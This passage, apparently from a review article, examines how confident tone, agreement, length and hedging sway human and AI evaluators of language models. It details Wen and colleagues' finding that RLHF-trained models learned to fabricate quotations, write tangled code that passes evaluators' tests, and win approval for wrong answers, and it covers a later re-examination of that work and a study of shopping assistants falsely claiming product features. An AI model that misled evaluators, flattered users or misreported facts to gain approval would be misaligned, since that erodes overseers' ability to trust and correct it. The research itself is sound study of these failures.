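The most direct evidence on tone comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some answers and cautious and unsure in others. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

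| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported fewer errors in them. The same was true of answers that misrepresented the text in the prompt. Researchers found this fault in 19.3 per cent of authoritative answers and crowdworkers in 2.6 per cent, while for cautious answers the figures were 14.6 and 8.5 per cent. The researchers' rates are rough, because they checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five conditions, and had designed the study themselves. Still, crowdworkers reported fewer faults where the researchers found more, so a real difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' reports.

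A confident tone therefore led people to misjudge correctness. The crowdworkers may have looked up fewer facts, or looked up as many and still believed the answer. Hosking and colleagues don't report how often anyone searched. Another of their results suggests that general impressions also influence judgements of correctness. Crowdworkers marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it belonged to a different prompt, although the mismatch doesn't make its statements false.

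Crowdworkers' quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complex language (0.53). People may like these styles, or better answers may tend to have them. Complex language did not noticeably change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, so people may prefer it even though it has little effect on how they judge the facts.

Evaluators don't seem to want emphatic certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Confident phrases were slightly more common in the answers that lost (2.95 per cent) than in those that won (2.72 per cent). Expressions of doubt were also more common in losing answers, and evaluators preferred both plain statements and confident phrases to them. A public reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an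 average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Training on such scores would therefore remove expressions of doubt long before it made answers more emphatic.

Zhou and colleagues also came close to measuring the decision to check. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later, though they never had to look anything up. They chose to rely on answers with confident openings nearly 90 per cent of the time and to look up about 90 per cent of those with doubtful openings. But they also relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, so adding a word like "definitely" could do little to reduce checking further.

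### Agreement and praise

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer lead people to prefer it, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Being truthful also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

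In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they showed five crowdworkers an answer that agreed with a mistaken user and one that explained the mistake, and asked which was better. The crowdworkers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so when they preferred the agreeing answer, it can't have been because they liked being told they were right. They also had no internet access, so the experiment shows how well people judge answers they can't check, but not whether agreement would make them check less.

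The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher on only 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions, and on a smaller share of misconceptions overall. Much of the agreeing answer's advantage over the bare correction therefore probably came from simply including an explanation.

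The pattern is weaker and less consistent in newer preference data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared HH-RLHF, from 2022, with two later datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people who asked their own questions, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

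| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Winner agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when a factual claim is valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, partly because the two answers usually agreed with the user to the same degree. But a reward model learns nothing about agreement from such pairs. When one answer agreed more than the other, it won 59 per cent of comparisons in both older datasets, equivalent to a lead of about 0.36 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is deserved, since the user was often right, but a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

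The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the evaluator also wrote the prompt, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. These public datasets also don't show what companies train on now. However, the small gap in Community Alignment shows that a preference for agreement isn't inevitable.

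The closest measure of praise in these data is agreement with users' claims about their own actions and work. When the claim was valid, the more agreeable answer led by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. When nobody could verify the claim, the leads were 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5. Annotators in Community Alignment also tended to reject answers that endorsed users' unsupported views of themselves, by 7.7 points. It is still unknown whether compliments or warmth make readers check less, because preference data don't record checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm lowered their accuracy and raised sycophancy, but this doesn't show how carefully people read warm answers.

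### Length and explanation

Longer answers can seem more reliable without being so. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They varied the explanation's length, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median length of up to 115 words. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

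Researchers measured how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones by the chance that a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that appears to be noise. This finding is only about misjudgement. Participants who judged the short-answer questions were told not to look anything up.

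Annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study also gave longer answers higher ratings, until repetition became a problem. The comparison didn't hold content fixed, so the longer answers may have contained more real detail.

An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it wasn't. Training that rewards explanations may therefore favour consistent ones, whether or not they are true.

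### What people do when they can check

Among six human experiments that varied how an answer was worded or presented, only two logged people's checks as they happened. Hosking and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues report no such logs, and Zhou and colleagues asked only what people would do. (Wen and colleagues also looked at evaluators' effort, but they compared models before and after training instead of varying a single feature.)

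In one of the two, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. The model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The links were real and mostly accurate. When the model was wrong, participants behaved as follows.

| What came with the wrong answer | Agreed with it | Opened a source | Wanted to ask a follow-up question | Minutes spent |
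|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | – | 65.3% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | – | 27.6% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 27.9% | 47.1% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 22.1% | 25.6% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people much less inclined to ask follow-up questions, but it is less certain that they made people open fewer sources. When the model was right, 25.0 per cent of participants opened a source if they were given an explanation, compared with 28.2 per cent if they were not, a difference that was not significant by the usual statistical standard (*p* = 0.086). The effect did not differ significantly when the model was wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

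Fewer clicks on sources also can't explain much of the harm. When sources were available, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 percentage points. Participants who opened a source accepted wrong answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those who didn't. Even if clicking caused that whole 13-point difference, losing about 6 clicks per hundred answers would add less than one point of agreement. The calculation is rough, because people who click may differ from people who don't. But it suggests that explanations increased agreement with wrong answers mainly by persuading people, including some who had looked at the sources, and so lowered *d* more than *c*.

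*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a study of medical questions, separated approval from checking more sharply. The researchers gave 192 people the same answers but varied how the model's uncertainty was displayed. One group saw no uncertainty, while others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Participants could open links or search the web, and the software logged both.

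The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group shown no information about uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. Both groups agreed with the model about equally often. Highlighted words raised agreement from 67 to 73 per cent but did not significantly reduce checking. So a feature can raise agreement or reduce checking without doing both.

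Searching less may have done little harm. People who saw the diagram searched on 34 per cent of the questions the model got wrong, about the same as the average in the group without it, but on only 16 per cent of those it got right. Both groups accepted 52 per cent of wrong answers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each group had 48 people and there were many outcomes to compare. Still, the results suggest that people can check less without missing more errors.

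Outside such experiments, people may check very little. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants used references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. People describe themselves as more careful than this. In interviews and written answers for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent said they verify everything and 51 per cent said they verify selectively. One explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", a rule that would let a fluent wrong answer go unchecked.

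Low rates of checking also limit the effect of deflection. When users click on only 12 per cent of references, a feature that discourages clicking can prevent at most those clicks. Deflection can have a larger effect on paid annotators who are told to verify facts, because they check more.

### Hedges and vague answers

Hedging has two opposite effects on approval. Evaluators dislike expressed doubt, but a qualified or vague claim is harder to mark wrong, and evaluators may forgive it more readily if it is wrong. In the savings example, a model could write, "Your savings have largely recovered, though the exact picture depends on how you measure it." This expresses hardly any doubt and doesn't answer the question, but an evaluator who does the sum and gets £90 may still accept it.

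A simple calculation shows when each effect should win. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is wrong and *s* the probability that an evaluator catches the error if the answer is plain. Count the approval lost through a caught error as one unit. A hedge costs *h* units on every answer, right or wrong, but lowers the expected cost of an error from *s* to *t*. Hedging pays when

$$q\,(s - t) > h$$

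Suppose evaluators catch 60 per cent of errors stated without a hedge, and each caught error loses one point of reward. If a hedge halves both the chance of a catch and the penalty, the expected penalty for a hedged error, *t*, is 0.15 points. If hedging also loses 0.1 points on every answer, it raises the expected reward only on questions that the model gets wrong more than 22 per cent of the time. If hurried evaluators catch only 20 per cent of unhedged errors, *t* falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. If they catch fewer than 10 per cent, hedging never raises the expected reward. The less carefully evaluators check, the more training favours assertion over hedging.

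The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were closer to careless than careful. They reported factual errors in only 4.3 per cent of ordinary answers, so even if hedging had prevented every report, it would have made little difference. Crowdworkers actually reported more errors in the cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer. They also gave the cautious answers the lowest quality ratings of any style.

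Open evasion was penalised even more heavily. Telling models to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent, and in a separate analysis refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault, including factual errors. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. There is good evidence that expressing doubt is penalised, but none of these studies compared a precise false claim with a vague version of the same claim, so the view that vagueness protects an answer still rests mostly on argument.

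A hedge is useful when it tracks real uncertainty, so that hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones. Zhou and colleagues found that this held to some extent in nine models from 2023. On four-option multiple-choice questions, confidently phrased answers were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged ones 32 per cent. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a better match by keeping only the ratings in which the wording fitted the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the questions did not improve.

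People can also learn to use an assistant's hedges. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which an assistant expressed certainty only when right and doubt only when wrong. After about 20 rounds with feedback, players relied on 99 per cent of the confident answers and about 1 per cent of the doubtful ones. In another version, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers early on and was well calibrated afterwards. Players still averaged only 86 per cent in the later rounds. When the assistant instead expressed too much doubt about right answers early on, they recovered to 98 per cent.

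A disclaimer that appears on every answer protects the model from blame without helping anyone decide what to check. Under the inequality, a policy that can predict its own errors gains by hedging only on risky questions, but if evaluators barely mind the hedge, it loses almost nothing by hedging everywhere. Reward models may not distinguish a useful hedge from an empty one. The one that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised openings that expressed doubt when no answer was attached, so the penalty could not have depended on whether the doubt was justified. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. An impersonal hedge could therefore protect a model from blame while leaving readers nearly as trusting as before.

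### Tired evaluators and automated ones

Annotators who work long shifts under pressure might lean harder on tone and length, but direct evidence is scarce. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators, who see disturbing material at high volume, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out the hypothesis that strained annotators favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, especially on prompts about distress. It includes a plan for testing this but no new data. If a fifth of comparisons came from strained annotators, and strain moved their choices by 15 percentage points, preferences overall would shift by 3 points. Researchers could look for such a shift by following each annotator's choices through a session, but public datasets seldom include annotators' identities or workloads.

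Annotators can also have a financial reason to skip checks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Taking that much longer would nearly halve the hourly wage of an annotator paid a fixed fee per comparison. But the task itself can encourage checking. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings followed errors more closely when annotators had first gone through a list of possible faults.

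Wording also sways automated evaluators. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers and told them to keep the scientific content. Five models, including one of those two, then reviewed the results. More cautious claims of novelty lowered the overall score by 0.35 points on average, while more assertive ones raised it by 0.19. Emphasising favourable comparisons more raised scores by 0.29, and playing them down lowered scores by 0.30. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference. The effects varied a good deal between reviewers, and the rewriting may have changed some content despite the instructions.

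These results concern preference, because the scores don't show whether a reviewing model missed an error or examined a paper less closely. The larger penalty for caution about novelty resembles the human dislike of doubt. Asking for stricter reviews lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to wording.

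## Did the best-known experiment show that training makes models mislead evaluators?

Studies of single features measure what evaluators like or overlook, but they don't train a model on those judgements. Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitate human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. People approved more of the later answers, although hardly any more were correct, and missed many more errors in them. Researchers who later examined the code found that the reading-comprehension half of the experiment had given the models too little information to find the right answers. The results are good evidence of what can happen when training cannot reward correct answers, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

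Wen and colleagues looked for what they call *unintended sophistry*, in which training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although no developer wanted this. When researchers induce the behaviour on purpose, it is *intended sophistry*. Most earlier experiments studied the intended kind, so sceptics could argue that the behaviour would not arise by itself. The two kinds may also differ inside the model, since a detector that worked on a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the one Wen and colleagues tested.

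### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages come from the public QuALITY dataset and average nearly 4,000 words. One answer was correct according to three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, and the other was the most popular wrong answer.

In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test automatically runs the program on some input and compares its output with the right one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

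Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 example arguments and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference programs. They then used PPO to raise one of three training rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading):** a reward model that had learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and their supporting arguments.
- **General reward (reading):** a reward model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
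- **Test-based reward (programming):** 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise.

The test-based reward stands in for an evaluator with little time. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The reward matched evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. That was nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

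Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task and 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, for the programming task. After a trial round, they kept 35 readers and 10 programmers, dropping people who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model blindly, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than a typical crowd. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer, and none judged the same question twice.

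A correct verdict in the reading task paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. Programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

| Programmer's stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, evaluators with a 50 per cent chance of being right earn the most by claiming certainty. They average $5 at full confidence, $3 at 75 per cent and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. They counted an answer as approved if the evaluator's confidence in it was above 50 per cent, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

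### More approval without more accuracy

Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per dataset from the policy before and after training, with these results:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Answers correct | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
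| Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong so often that they would have done better by tossing a coin.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates in each comparison are for the same questions. There were about 100 such questions in each setting, which gives each rise a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, smaller than the measured rises of 18 to 24 points. The error rate went up for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of evaluators in the three settings, so the rises were not caused by a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest. It depends on ten people and only just passes the usual test of significance (*p* = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading result).

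With the task-specific reward, the arguments seem to have become more convincing only for wrong answers. About half of the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would alone raise overall approval by about 12 points. Overall approval rose by only 6, so approval of right answers must have fallen, perhaps by 10 points. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate comes from a subset of the questions.

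### How wrong answers became convincing

The starting policy already made up evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence looked better. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The starting policy argued for the wrong answer in general terms. The trained policy supported the same wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

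Wen and colleagues also noticed that the trained policy's arguments were more consistent. The starting policy sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained policy defended the same answer throughout, and evaluators found false steps in its reasoning harder to spot. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked up the quotation could be reassured.

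In the programming task, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all the evaluator's tests. One problem gave a list of ones and minus ones and asked whether the numbers in a chosen stretch could add up to zero. The starting policy put its faulty reasoning in a short, clearly named function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained policy wrote nested loops with no such function. Its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's tests. The starting policy's program, which evaluators had recognised as wrong, passed 58.3 per cent.

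Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation, which requires no such prediction, is that training rewarded programs for handling simple inputs, and evaluators tested them on simple inputs.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read in general, with fewer helper functions and more branching. The programming reward came from automatic tests, which work equally well on clear and tangled code, so training cannot have favoured tangled code because it confused people. The tangling must have been a side effect of something else that raised the reward, or of some other feature of the training, and it happened to make human checking harder. The reading rewards, by contrast, came from models trained on human verdicts, so they could pass on a human weakness for plausible arguments.

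### Did evaluators check less?

On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. They still made more mistakes. In the terms used earlier, the probability that a check finds an existing error (*d*) fell, while the amount of checking (*c*) did not. Because 540 seconds is close to the ten-minute limit, evaluators had little room to spend more time, but they could easily have spent less.

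The reading task is less informative about how much evaluators checked the answers. They used the full three minutes before and after training, but most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 4,000-word passage, so they could only search it for relevant parts. The timings don't show how evaluators divided the three minutes between the passage and the policy's argument. A persuasive argument might have led them to search the passage less.

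As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of model with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, which suggests that the training procedure worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the programming task, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

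The control is harder to interpret on the reading task. The reward depended only on which answer the policy chose, so training did nothing to improve the arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". An unsure verdict counts as a rejection, which would lower the false positive rate even if evaluators were no better at finding errors. The control still supports the view that the imperfect reward made the wrong answers persuasive, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

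Programming accuracy barely improved under the test-based reward, which is odd because correct programs always earned the full reward. Wrong programs could earn it too, by passing the two simplest tests. If training simply reweighted answers to a single prompt by their scores, correct programs would become more common along with the wrong ones that passed those tests. But the policy had to apply what it learned to new problems, and handling simple inputs presumably carries over more easily than solving hard puzzles. The later re-examination found another possible reason, a limit on the length of programs.

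### What the models could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, appeared on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, which had published the original paper a year earlier. The three researchers had posted a version on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models, and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. The training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

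They then noticed that their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B on 88.5 per cent of questions. A policy that nearly always gives the same letter is right about half the time, whatever the passage contains.

The policy may have behaved like this because the code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 could accept 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened texts and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. It judged that 88.6 per cent of the shortened training stories and 86.4 per cent of the shortened validation stories did not. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge here, since it answered 95 and 92 per cent of the questions correctly from the full text.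 But some of the stories that failed this test may still have contained useful hints.

The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's response, not the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories, so it could learn which arguments tend to sound right but could not check them against the text. The people whose judgements it imitated had also worked without the full story, but they had other help, including debates between opposing sides and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

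Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this. Wen and colleagues' appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably assume the omission was shorthand.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected 30 to 35 per cent of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, because a program that exceeded it would fail. This could explain why the trained policy wrote tangled programs under a reward that ignored readability. The limit could also have reduced accuracy if correct solutions were often too long. They did not test either effect, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

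### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could accept longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer instead of justifying a choice it had already made. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original experiment.

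| Reading task, general reward | Policy saw | Reward model saw | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Opening of the story | No story | about 52% → about 50% |
| New model and prompts, full story | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| New model and prompts, original cuts | Opening of the story | No story | stayed near chance (50%) |

With the full story, training raised the policy's accuracy from 36 to 70 per cent, according to an appendix. The difference between the two runs with the new model shows that most of the gain came from access to the story. As in the worked example, once the reward model can recognise correct answers, they can receive higher rewards than answers that only sound correct.

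The run with the original cuts is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy. Accuracy no longer fell in this run, so by their definition the hacking had disappeared even without the full story. They conclude that the original result is fragile, since a change of model or prompts removed it. But the original fall was only 1.8 points, or four or five questions out of 250, and could easily be chance. A training reward that rises while accuracy stays near 50 per cent still fits the hypothesis that Wen and colleagues set out to test. It also counts as reward hacking in the broader sense used earlier, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. Nobody tested whether people would have approved more of the wrong answers, which is the important question.

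The same gap affects the successful repair. Higher accuracy means fewer errors, but the remaining errors could still have become more convincing, as they did in the worked example. In the original experiment with the general reward, approved errors rose from about 22 to 35 per cent of all answers. The repaired policy got 28 per cent of its answers wrong. If evaluators approved those wrong answers at the rate seen after the original training (70.2 per cent), approved errors would make up roughly 20 per cent of all answers (0.28 × 0.702). That is slightly less than before the original training, even though the false positive rate would be much higher.

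The new prompts may also have changed more than the order of reasoning and answer. They told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not, and that unverified quotations would count against it. They also told the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Invented quotations were among the tricks that had fooled people in the original experiment, so the repair made one form of deception less likely to be rewarded, as well as restoring missing information. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes the comparison with the original less direct.

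Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They repaired one of the three settings and did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget was tight. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same faults, since its reward model was not trained on any stories, but they did not test this.

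### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong post includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system researchers build to show a problem so that they can study it. They write that they included flawed reward models by design but did not intend the policies to deceive people. They had not prompted the policies to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They argue that a pipeline should not count as intentionally producing bad behaviour merely because its reward can be exploited, since ordinary preference models can be exploited too.

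The researchers defend the experiment as realistic, saying that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents, even if the leading laboratories have it. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

This reply is partly persuasive, because a faulty reward can produce a misleading model without anyone wanting one, and an overlooked fault in the code is a good example of how that might happen. But the reply does less to defend the paper's other claim, that the behaviour emerges from standard practice. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could consult the passage for three minutes, which is still better than never seeing it. The argument about hurried people also addresses only the task-specific reward, not the general one. Even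 developers with little computing power would have reason to avoid questions that their model cannot answer from the text it receives.

In 2026 a reader commented on the LessWrong post that the original paper had contrasted its natural setup with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. That contrast is much weaker if the flaws were deliberate, as the reply states. The reader also objected that other researchers had cited the paper as a natural example of misaligned behaviour. Lang and colleagues, for instance, describe it as the work most closely related to their theory of partly informed evaluators, and as empirical evidence from some settings. Wen and colleagues have not replied in the discussion since.

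Chandna and colleagues argue that the experiment should be classed as intended sophistry, but that label doesn't fit well either, because Wen and colleagues did not aim to make their models mislead people. The behaviour was plausibly unintended, though the training that produced it was unusual.

### What is left of the result

The human study's measurements still stand, though nobody has repeated the study. Evaluators who earned more for being right accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The re-examination disputed what kind of training had misled these evaluators, but did not dispute that they were misled.

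In the reading task, the policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. The policy could therefore increase its reward mainly by arguing better for answers that were largely guesses. Real training can come close to this when a question is beyond the model's ability and the evaluator sees only the finished answer. The experiment makes it plausible that training in such cases produces more convincing errors. It provides little evidence about questions that a model can answer, and the repaired run suggests that training on those can mostly reward accuracy.

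The programming result is stronger evidence about ordinary training. The starting model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems, most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward partly tracked correctness. But the experiment used ten evaluators and an artificial reward based on two tests, and nobody has rerun it without the length limits.

Neither task gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size in current systems. The rises of 18 to 24 points come from models with about 7 billion parameters, and the largest come from the reading task, which had the less realistic setup. A better estimate would require training a policy with both it and its reward model given the full text, then having people judge the answers the policy still gets wrong.

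## What do other training experiments show?

The faults in the reading task left it unclear whether a model that can see the right answer would still learn to give a convincing wrong one. In two other experiments, a shopping assistant and a booking assistant had relevant facts that the user lacked. Training on the user's approval made both assistants misreport those facts far more often. But language models played the users, so the results are better evidence of what models learn from such approval than of whether real people would give it. Experiments on how confident models sound have had more mixed results, including some improvements.

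### A shop where only the assistant knows the products

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that help customers choose between three products. Customers see the prices and have one requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The assistant also sees a table of each product's eight features, with some entries unspecified.

The assistants were versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) from an earlier experiment that Liang, Hu and colleagues describe in *RLHS* (2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistant, decided what to buy, and picked the more satisfying of two conversations before learning whether the product met the requirement. The training data contained 10,000 such choices.

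For the test, the researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made the required feature present, unspecified or absent, which gave 3,600 cases. Another model classified what the assistant told the customer. These are the shares of answers claiming that the product had the feature:

| Required feature | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
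| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Since the three cases were equally common, the product data supported 73 per cent of Llama 3's positive claims before training and only 39 per cent afterwards. If an assistant answered yes every time, the data would support 33 per cent of its claims.

When a feature was absent, the assistant had that information in its prompt, so missing information could not excuse a false claim, as it might when a feature was unspecified. Llama 3 correctly reported an absent feature 62 per cent of the time before training and 26 per cent of the time afterwards.

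The customer couldn't check a claim before giving feedback, so there were no checks for training to discourage. The result fits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which the person judging can't tell a false "yes" from a true one and likes it better than an honest "no".

### Claims that stop following the model's own estimates

Training might have confused the assistant about the products, or it might only have changed what the assistant told customers. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth:

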